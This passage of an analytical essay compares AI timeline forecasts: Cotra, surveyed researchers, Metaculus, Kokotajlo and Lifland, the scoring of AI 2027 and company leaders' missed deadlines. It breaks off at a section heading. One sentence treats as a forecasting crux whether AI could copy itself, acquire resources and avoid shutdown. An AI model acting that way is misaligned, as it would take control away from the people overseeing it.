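In 2021, the community's dates were close to those of outside experts. Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and he read surveyed AI researchers' answers as 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures forecasters moved their August dates earlier and predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Surveyed researchers had also moved their dates earlier, but not nearly as far. Their most recent date for machines that can do every task was 2042.

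The main forecasts since 2020 differ in what they date, what evidence they use and how much they expect AI to speed up AI research:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Main evidence | Feedback from AI to AI research | Median | Given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | Training computation, compared with biology | Not in the model | About 2050 | 2020 |
| Davidson's priors | AGI | Years, researchers and computation spent without success | None | After 2100 | 2021 |
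| Cotra | Transformative AI | The same model, plus progress in language models | Strong once AI automates most machine-learning research | About 2040 | 2022 |
| Tournament superforecasters | "Advanced AI" | Base rates, past technologies, modest trends | Left to each forecaster | 2060 | 2022 |
| Samotsvety | AGI | Pooled judgement | Left to each forecaster | 2041 | January 2023 |
| Aschenbrenner | AI that does an AI researcher's work | Growth in effective compute | Large, but mostly after the milestone | None; "strikingly plausible" by 2027 | June 2024 |
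| Surveyed AI researchers | Every task | Knowledge of the field | Left to each respondent | 2042 | December 2024 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Every occupation | Knowledge of the field | Left to each respondent | 2098 | December 2024 |
| LEAP experts | AGI that most panellists accept | Individual judgement | Left to each panellist | 2050, if before 2100 | Spring 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | Pooled judgement | Left to each forecaster | October 2032 | July 2026 |
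| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Time horizons, coding uplift, revenue | Built into the model | November 2027 | August 2026 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Time horizons, coding uplift, revenue | Built into the model | January 2030 | August 2026 |
| AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic | Present speed-up counted; most methods leave out any further one | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |

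The community's dates were not always earlier than outsiders' dates. Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, but his rule gave AGI only a 20% chance this century, and the researchers' date of 2042 is earlier than Cotra's first date. Still, apart from Metaculus, every forecast of a date before 2035 concerns something that software could achieve inside one company.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND trace the disagreement to three questions: whether scaling up present systems will be enough to reach AGI, how fast AI would then improve itself, and how quickly society would put it to use. People who think present methods will suffice tend to give dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Those who think some new ideas are needed give the mid-2030s to the 2040s, and those who think deep learning will hit a fundamental limit give the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for the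 technology but expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later. Sarma and colleagues also noticed that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo and Lifland are an example.

### Different milestones

An AI could replace a company's programmers years before it changes most people's jobs. How much of the gap this delay explains depends on which forecasts one compares.

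Until July 2025, Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. The surveyed researchers had given 2098 for the automation of every occupation, 67 years after Lifland's date. Their answer for every task was 2042, 11 years after his. In this comparison, the choice of question accounts for more than four-fifths of the gap.

The LEAP experts' median date for AGI was roughly 2057, allowing for the chance that it doesn't arrive this century. At the start of 2026, Lifland had put the Automated Coder in early 2032, 25 years before the panel's AGI date. He had put TED-AI, which is much closer to the panel's definition of AGI, in January 2035. Using TED-AI for the comparison therefore narrows the gap by only three years, to 22. The panel's date also depends on when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives, but hardly two decades.

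### Which past to compare with

Community forecasters mostly extend recent trends in computing, benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can complete, while sceptics more often start from how past technologies spread or from past AI predictions that failed.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tried to turn the reaction "that's too wild" into a starting probability. If a founder says a start-up will be the next Google, one can reply that there are perhaps millions of start-ups and almost none become Google. The claim that transformative AI will arrive this century invites similar objections, but the starting probability depends heavily on what one compares it to.

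The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, which makes a jump to 30% a year look very unlikely. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection based on that longer record has it becoming explosive between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky used the projection to show that explosive growth wasn't an absurd idea, but he didn't rely on it for a date. He also admitted that the recent record made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036, because AI that was about to transform the economy should already be speeding up growth. Many of the community's current dates are 2036 or earlier.

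He gave less weight to the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. According to a history he cites, excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts treated it as a medium-term prospect afterwards. The boom of the early 1980s was about commercial programs for narrow tasks. This is a fair defense of mainstream experts, but Vinge and the young Yudkowsky, who influenced the community far more, published their failed predictions in the 1990s and around 2001.

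Extending a trend also assumes that present methods can sustain it. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers may use up the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows how well artificial data can replace it. Critics such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and can't plan. But critics of current methods don't always predict a late date. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer.

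Forecasts can differ by decades because of the choice of comparison. Erdil said he would have more or less agreed with Cotra in 2023 if he had not doubted the compute model. That would have put his median about 13 years away instead of 40, so his doubts explain about 27 of the 36 years between his median and Kokotajlo's.

The superforecasters seem to have had similar doubts, since their slower inputs accounted for less than a third of the gap between Epoch's model and their own forecast.

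### How much feedback can change a date

Suppose some measure of AI's ability must rise by eight units to reach a threshold, and it rises by one unit a year. At a constant speed this takes eight years. If AI doubles the pace of research when progress is halfway there, the remaining four units take two years:

4 + (4 ÷ 2) = 6 years

Now suppose the pace doubles again each time the remaining distance halves:

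4 + 1 + ¼ + … = 5⅓ years

This feedback shortens the wait by a third. However strong it is, it cannot shorten the wait by more than the four years that remained when it began. When Davidson let AI speed up its own development in his model, the median moved from 2053 to 2043, which similarly cut the wait from 2023 by about a third.

Adding feedback shortens an expected wait of thirty years by about ten years, but an expected wait of eight years by less than three. That isn't enough to explain a gap between 2030 and 2057. Feedback matters more after the threshold, when all the progress happens at the faster pace.

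Sarma and colleagues describe three views of that period. In the gradual view, AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and people see the effects of each stage before the next. In the rapid view, a laboratory could make years of progress in months before outsiders notice. The third view is that superintelligence would come a decade or more after automated research, because ideas get harder to find or experiments have to wait for hardware.

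Evidence that AI is doing more of the research won't by itself show that progress is speeding up. The RAND team points out that companies may need more automation just to keep the present pace. Some sceptics go further and argue that if AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough that present systems can't make, faster coding and testing would do little to bring it forward.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for slow effects. They think AI is important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. But they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, and they reject scenarios in which it suddenly becomes superintelligent.

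*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into stages, each with its own limits on speed. Narayanan gives an example in a slide presentation of the same name. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product built on them, and individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. The last stage is adaptation, when people and organisations change how they do things, which took factories decades with electricity. Narayanan also stresses the gap between a model and a product, because a test of the model doesn't show whether the product is useful.

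In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that they don't expect self-improving AI to escape these limits, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system. For example, researchers running a drug trial still have to wait to see what happens to the patients, however capable the software that designed the drug.

*Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027* and identifies where they disagree. In *AI 2027*, a company builds superintelligence in relative isolation, so most of the slow stages come afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress itself to depend on repeated exchange between research and everyday use.

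AI research fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less easily, because a company that builds a coding agent can use it the same day on its own code and computers. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is some evidence that a laboratory can speed up without waiting for the rest of the economy. But that evidence applies best to well-specified tasks, which depend least on outside feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption has held up better, because AI had changed GDP and employment little by late 2026.

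Sarma and colleagues summarise another reply, that very capable AI would remove the obstacles to its own adoption. It could learn on the job and adapt to each organisation, and competitors' progress would push firms to use it. This is plausible for a system that can already do most cognitive work, but it is a weaker reason to expect such a system soon.

Members of the community were still writing rebuttals to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in 2026. *AI is not normal technology*, posted on LessWrong that year, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. A commenter complained that the post largely repeated an earlier reply by Scott Alexander. Narayanan and Kapoor were turning the essay into a book, which had not yet come out at the time of the discussion.

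Narayanan and Kapoor's later guide changed little of the thesis. Many readers had become interested in it after GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, because they had never argued that the next model would be poor. They allowed that the framework might eventually need revising, and they had said from the start that they were stating a worldview, not defending a single proposition. The thesis is therefore hard to compare with a median, since "decades" could describe many different dates. It can explain why an economist's date for a transformed economy is much later than Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder, but it gives less reason to doubt Kokotajlo's date itself.

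### Eight weeks of argument

If the two sides disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The institute recruited eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

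Over eight weeks, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group a median of 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk. The organisers chose a few dozen of about 250 ideas for the participants to forecast.

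The two groups agreed about one long-range date and disagreed enormously about another. These are their medians:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Such AI exists by 2100, but people don't deploy it widely | 4% | 20.4% |
| A year of more than 15% economic growth before 2070 | 43% | 2% |
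| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before discussion | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after discussion | 20% | 0.12% |

The agreement about 2100 leaves room for large differences over timing, because people who expect powerful AI in 2035 and people who expect it in 2085 can both give a 90% chance of it arriving by 2100. But it does show that these sceptics mostly weren't claiming that such AI was impossible. They expected that, as with driverless cars, a long list of important tasks would remain for people even after AI could do 95% of cognitive work, and they thought physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones. Three of the eleven sceptics said AI would never displace humans as the main force.

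The sceptics were sometimes less cautious than the concerned group about near-term capabilities. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, under the study's definition, while the concerned group gave 10%. But they gave only a 2% chance that AI would create and deploy new AI by itself by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10%.

Discussion moved the risk estimates very little, and some of the movement had other causes. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Rosenberg and colleagues compared risk estimates, not dates, from before and after the discussion, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's timeline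 changed.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments well. Waiting until 2030 may not resolve much of it either. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

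The study is small, and its organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so its medians don't represent either community. Still, it suggests that the groups disagreed about how to reason as well as about AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group thought first of what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

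### Who joins and whom they trust

People who expect AI soon have more reason to join a community that worries about it. In the older data on published predictions, AGI researchers' median date was 18 years earlier than other AI researchers', which suggests that this kind of selection could matter a lot. But the data don't show why the dates differed. Some AGI researchers may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic, while others may have become optimistic by studying the problem.

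Selection also does not easily explain when the gap opened. People had been choosing to join the community for years by 2021, yet Karnofsky's dates that year nearly matched those of the surveyed researchers. Selection would have to have become much stronger since then to explain the later gap.

Deference could help explain the earlier dates, because one respected forecaster's revision can move many others. Cotra openly deferred to people at METR and Redwood Research, and when forecasters defer to the same people, their shared errors don't average out. The adversarial collaboration found signs of deference on both sides. One of the sceptics' most informative cruxes was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI, and one of the concerned group's was whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried. The sceptics mostly didn't care what the alignment researchers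 concluded. Rosenberg and colleagues think people most likely follow their peers because a peer's change of mind would suggest new evidence, which is a sensible reason if the peers have looked at that evidence independently.

The community can also lose touch with outside opinion. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a participant in the 2022 tournament who had spent so much time on LessWrong that he was unprepared to argue with intelligent people who thought AI was mostly hype. Karnofsky had acknowledged in 2021 that the discussion was "small, homogeneous and insular". He still thought people shouldn't wait for a mature academic field before acting, because one might take decades to develop.

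Early dates can also attract money and attention. Sarma and colleagues note that the companies making the largest investments often publish the most aggressive dates, so the investments and the dates can appear to confirm each other. Karnofsky disclosed that he helped run Open Philanthropy, which produced most of the technical reports he relied on, though it also commissioned outside experts to criticise several of them. None of this shows that anyone changed a forecast for money. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, although the scenario's fame gave them an obvious incentive to keep the earlier ones.

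Outside experts have their own reasons to give later dates. Predicting an imminent upheaval can make an academic look foolish, and Karnofsky admitted that he had sometimes found the idea too wild himself. If embarrassment had a large effect, researchers should give earlier dates in surveys than in public. In AI Impacts' older data, they gave later dates in surveys, which is evidence against embarrassment as the main explanation.

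There is better evidence that many outsiders follow AI less closely than the community does. Only about a tenth of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. In the adversarial collaboration, one sceptic who had to forecast the price of computing wrote, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here". Inattention could explain why outsiders were slow to notice faster progress, but the community may still have misinterpreted that progress.

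A forecaster's motive is a good reason to check their argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Titotal found mistakes in the *AI 2027* model by reading its code, and they would be mistakes regardless of motive. Motives matter more when a forecast rests on personal judgement. Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and nobody else can reproduce that judgement.

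## How the record can be scored

Nobody can reproduce another forecaster's judgement, but a good enough record of past forecasts would show how much weight to give it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the method of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert predictions. The forecaster ties the prediction to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits to see whether it comes true.

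Dates for the singularity don't fit this method well. People don't agree on what would count as the singularity, and most of the community's median dates for earlier milestones are still ahead. Forecasts of human extinction fit even less well, because nobody would be left to score a correct one. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, starting from a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People could observe these disasters, which may reveal something about the larger risks.

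Readers can already check deadlines that have passed, milestones on the way to transformative AI, the inputs to a forecasting model, and the direction in which forecasters revise their dates. Inputs alone aren't enough to determine when transformative AI will arrive because, as with Bio Anchors, they don't show how much computation it needs.

### What one outcome can show

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 10%. The evidence from each outcome is the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

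arrival: 50% ÷ 10% = 5 to 1 for the first forecaster

no arrival: 90% ÷ 50% = 1.8 to 1 for the second

One forecaster might give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date, and another might give it 10%. A reader who began with equal trust in the two would be 83% confident in the first forecaster if it arrived by then, but only 64% confident in the second if it didn't. The second forecaster would need to be right about three times in this way, on unrelated questions, to outweigh one such success for the first. The first forecaster also risks less, because their Brier score (lower is better) is 0.25 either way, while the second's is 0.81 if transformative AI arrives by the date and 0.01 if it doesn't.

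The forecasts that Kokotajlo and Lifland published in August 2026 make a similar pair, with the roles reversed. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, and Lifland gave slightly over 50%. If one hasn't arrived by then, the evidence will favour Lifland by nearly 5 to 1, and if one has, it will favour Kokotajlo by about 1.8 to 1. Earlier deadlines provide much less evidence. Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance by January 2027, so if one hasn't arrived by then, the evidence against him can't be stronger than about 1.1 to 1, whichever forecaster he is compared with.

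Whether or not AGI arrives by the 2030s, the outcome won't show that a forecaster is well calibrated. Calibration means that, across many forecasts, events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and AGI will arrive at most once. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions about what AI would still be unable to do by the end of the year. One, held with 80% confidence, was that AI wouldn't play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old. By June a Claude model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, so the prediction appears to have failed. That alone doesn't show poor calibration, since a forecaster who makes five predictions at 80% confidence should expect about one to fail.

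Surveys with many milestones allow a better test. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged it "just right", with dates too early for six milestones and too late for another six. Well-calibrated 50% dates would produce about that split, but twelve results are a small sample. Even if the results were independent, six out of twelve would be compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 79%.

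Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before any question has resolved. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and found most of them too confident. If no single answer to a question falls inside more than half of the intervals, at least half of them will be wrong whatever happens.

### The grading of *AI 2027*

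*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) is the most detailed scoring of a community forecast. It compares the AI 2027 scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write, with what had happened by the end of 2025. It converts each numerical prediction into a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast.

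Three simplified examples from the data show how a multiplier works. *AI 2027* had the leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October, six months after publication:

2 months ÷ 6 months ≈ 0.33

On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%:

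(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) ≈ 0.19

Revenue grows by multiples, so the comparison uses logarithms. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024. The scenario predicted $18 billion a year later, and the actual figure was about $20 billion:

log(20 ÷ 5.5) ÷ log(18 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.09

Across all the numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Growth in computing was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the size of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they were very unsure. For AI's contribution to software research, they compared one estimate with another and found it behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

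The growth of METR's 80% time horizon can be scored against two forecasts. The horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder on the scenario's schedule, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the chart the authors had shared, which contained an error. The first comparison tests the model, but a critic could fairly insist on the second because it tests what many readers were shown.

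The method of averaging matters too. The figure of 65% gives equal weight to each category of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing, which had gone well, so an average over predictions gives computing almost half the weight. With invented numbers, suppose the seven computing predictions each score 1, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, score 0.55:

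average of predictions: (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55) ÷ 15 = 0.76

average of categories: (1 + 4 × 0.55) ÷ 5 = 0.64

Averaging by category is better for a forecast about what AI can do, because computing is an input and the forecasters were much less sure what capabilities it would produce. It also gave them the lower grade, so this choice was not self-serving.

In July 2026 they added a note that newer data put the pace nearer 75%, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 70% to 90% in August. The scenario places the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those waits by the pace gives:

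| Graded | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| July 2026 | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | March to October 2027 | April 2028 to March 2029 |

These dates assume the pace stays constant. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing and staff, which moved their version of the first row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

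Lifland and Kokotajlo graded most of the scenario's descriptions as on pace, though grading these left more room for generosity. The scenario had coding agents taking instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. They didn't think there had been much use of that kind, but they accepted the prediction in spirit because people were letting agents work more independently. They also recorded some misses, including the leading company's lead, which the scenario put at three to nine months and they estimated at zero to two.

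### Other people's grades

Outsiders have also graded the scenario, with mixed results. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, follows 53 predictions. It counted 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, together 51% of the total. Benchmark scores and increases in computing were mostly behind schedule, while predictions about security tended to come true early. *AI 2027* placed an AI with dangerous hacking skills in early 2027. According to the tracker, Claude Mythos Preview reached this point about a year sooner, when it found thousands of unknown software flaws.

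The tracker disagrees with the authors about computing, which they marked as mostly on pace. Their verdicts are two months apart, but a bigger problem is that companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so graders have to estimate the outcome too.

*Checking in on AI-2027* checked individual predictions, including one about OSWorld, a test of computer use. The scenario predicted a score of 65% in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62% in late September. The post calls this "remarkably accurate", but a revised version had replaced the original test, and on it one older model scored eight points higher than before and another seven points lower. The prediction was close, but because changing the test shifted those scores by more than three points, nobody can say it was accurate to within three points.

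The forecasting company FutureSearch may be the most useful judge of *AI 2027*. Its forecasters studied the scenario's models before publication and concluded that a superhuman coder would take longer to arrive than *AI 2027* projected, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later they wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. They weren't fully independent, since they had made their own versions of the models, but they had less reason than the scenario's authors to judge it favorably.

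### A survey of forecasts for 2025

*AI 2027* reflects the views of a few people, but a survey by AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, recruited mainly through its newsletter and X. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Almost three-quarters of the respondents reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The results therefore test the community's short-range forecasting more than expert opinion in general.

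| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
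| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median respondent was very close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some of this accuracy came from late information. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and its 24% score on FrontierMath already exceeded earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts.

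The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give a non-expert real help with a biological weapon.

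The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Roughly half of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from the survey's outdated starting figure, as the three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold in a year, even though the respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else. They also overestimated how much the public would worry.

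Forecasters don't always err in this direction. Open Philanthropy examined an earlier Metaculus tournament and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

In the survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 made short-range forecasts about as accurate as those of respondents who expected them later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example. Good short-range forecasts can show who understands the trend, but they may not settle the argument over timelines, because differences in that understanding may not explain why some people expect AGI sooner than others.

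### Company leaders and their deadlines

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated AI progress, though he thought they did so only slightly. Anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

Todd also graded his own predictions. In a March 2025 article, he had described where recent trends would lead by the end of 2026 if they continued. He judged about three of those descriptions to be on track and three or four to be too slow. Of his later formal forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow. His one possible overestimate was that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026.

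The comparison covers a period when AI progressed unusually quickly. Someone who always expects rapid progress will look skilful in such a period, whether or not they could have seen a slowdown coming. Todd's rule for company leaders is also very forgiving, since it lets a forecast run to three times its deadline. Their short deadlines look much worse when taken literally:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
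|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google | Deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed, on most readings |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Jason Clinton, Anthropic | AI employees with their own memories and company accounts | April 2026 | Missed, according to Futurism |
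| Dario Amodei | AI does everything a software engineer does | July 2026 to January 2027 | Window still open |
| Sam Altman | AGI | January 2029 | Still ahead |

The score for Amodei's code prediction can depend heavily on how it is read. In March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took him to mean code at his own company. Seven months after the prediction, Amodei indicated that it had come true there, but Redwood Research doubted it. *2025 in AI predictions* also concluded that he was probably wrong, though its author wouldn't have been surprised by a fairly high true figure. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be* (2026) said the prediction had "failed utterly".

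Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Amodei was describing engineers at Anthropic who let Claude write the code and then edited it. If that was typical of the company, this prediction fits Todd's rule quite well. Amodei also said that a model "might" do all of a software engineer's work in six to 12 months, wording he could defend whatever happens.

Musk's prediction has moved. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways* reports that in June 2026 he said AI smarter than humans in every way was probably no more than a year or two away. The second standard may be stricter, but the expected wait was no shorter after eighteen months.

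Altman has said that OpenAI's predictions were roughly right about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, suggests possible reasons why executives had begun to sound calmer about jobs: they had been wrong, they wanted to avoid alarming people, or they had exaggerated earlier to attract attention. Marcus, in *Promises are cheap*, argues that company leaders face no penalty for bold predictions, which help to raise the value of their companies. This is a reason to discount their dates, but it doesn't establish by how much, and Marcus's own record includes dismissing Schmidt's mathematics forecast as fantasy.

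AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the olympiad gold medal came true, and the other four were too optimistic. But the site logs the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, while Todd's comparison relies mostly on panels that answered the same questions. A collection of loud forecasts will make the field look too optimistic even if most forecasters were too cautious.

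Forecasters can also choose which of their own forecasts to publicize. Harford describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who heavily advertised his successes. A fair record has to include every forecast a person made, or at least a set that someone chose before knowing the results.

### What repeated revision shows

A forecaster's changes of mind can be evidence of bias before the event arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance and expects next year's news to raise that to 60% or lower it to 20%, with equal probability. The expected change is zero:

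0.5 × (+20) + 0.5 × (−20) = 0 percentage points

If a forecaster at 40% thinks a rise to 60% is more likely than a fall to 20%, their estimate should already be above 40%. Well-calibrated forecasters can expect to change their minds, but they can't predict in which direction on average. A long drift in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster keeps underreacting to the same kind of evidence, while movement in both directions does not.

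This rule holds exactly for probabilities, but an honest forecaster's median date should move a little later with each year that passes without an arrival. For example, a forecaster at the start of 2026 might give an 8% chance that transformative AI arrives that year, a 16% chance that it comes in 2027 and a 52% chance that it comes by the end of 2030. The median falls in 2030. If 2026 passes without an arrival and nothing else changes, the forecaster removes that 8% and rescales the rest, which moves the median to mid-2031. After an uneventful 2027, it moves to mid-2033. This effect can't explain a median that moves steadily earlier.

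The published medians, each from the forecasters' own accounts or the site's own question, moved as follows:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Successive medians | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020–2023 | Transformative AI, then 99% of remote jobs | 2050, 2040, 2036 | Earlier each time |
| Surveyed researchers, 2016–2024 | Every task | 2061, about 2060, 2047, 2042 | Earlier each time |
| Metaculus, 2020–2026 | "First general AI system" | 2070, 2031, 2033, 2032 | Both ways |
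| Kokotajlo, 2021 to January 2026 | AGI | 2029, 2027, 2028, 2030 | Both ways |
| Lifland, 2021 to January 2026 | AGI | 2060, 2031, 2033, 2035 | Both ways |

Cotra and the surveyed researchers seem to have started with dates that were too late, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. Most of the researchers' change came in a single 13-year jump, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported for 2023, and anyone can be greatly surprised once. Cotra was reacting to the same progress in language models, so the two rows aren't independent. Her milestone also changed in 2023.

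Kokotajlo's dates show no long drift, but they did move in runs. He moved them later three times in 2025, in February, August and November, and earlier three times in 2026, in April, August and November. If three moves each way came in random order, all the moves in one direction would come before all the moves in the other one time in ten. The runs could mean that he reacts to new evidence in several steps, but six moves are too few to tell.

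The score also depends on when the record is judged. In June 2025, *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) predicted that AGI would keep seeming to be just around the corner, with the date slipping each time. By January 2026 this seemed a good description. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, retelling a *Guardian* report, quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many people had moved their dates later over the past year. Ten months later, Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* complained instead that people were months late in moving their dates earlier.

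Valentine proposed that if the situation in 2028 feels "basically like it does today", the community should pause and reconsider its focus on doom. Setting this test in advance makes a failed prediction harder to explain away. But Valentine admitted to not knowing how to define the condition precisely, and people who disagree about AI now will probably disagree about whether 2028 feels different.

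### Where a score can mislead

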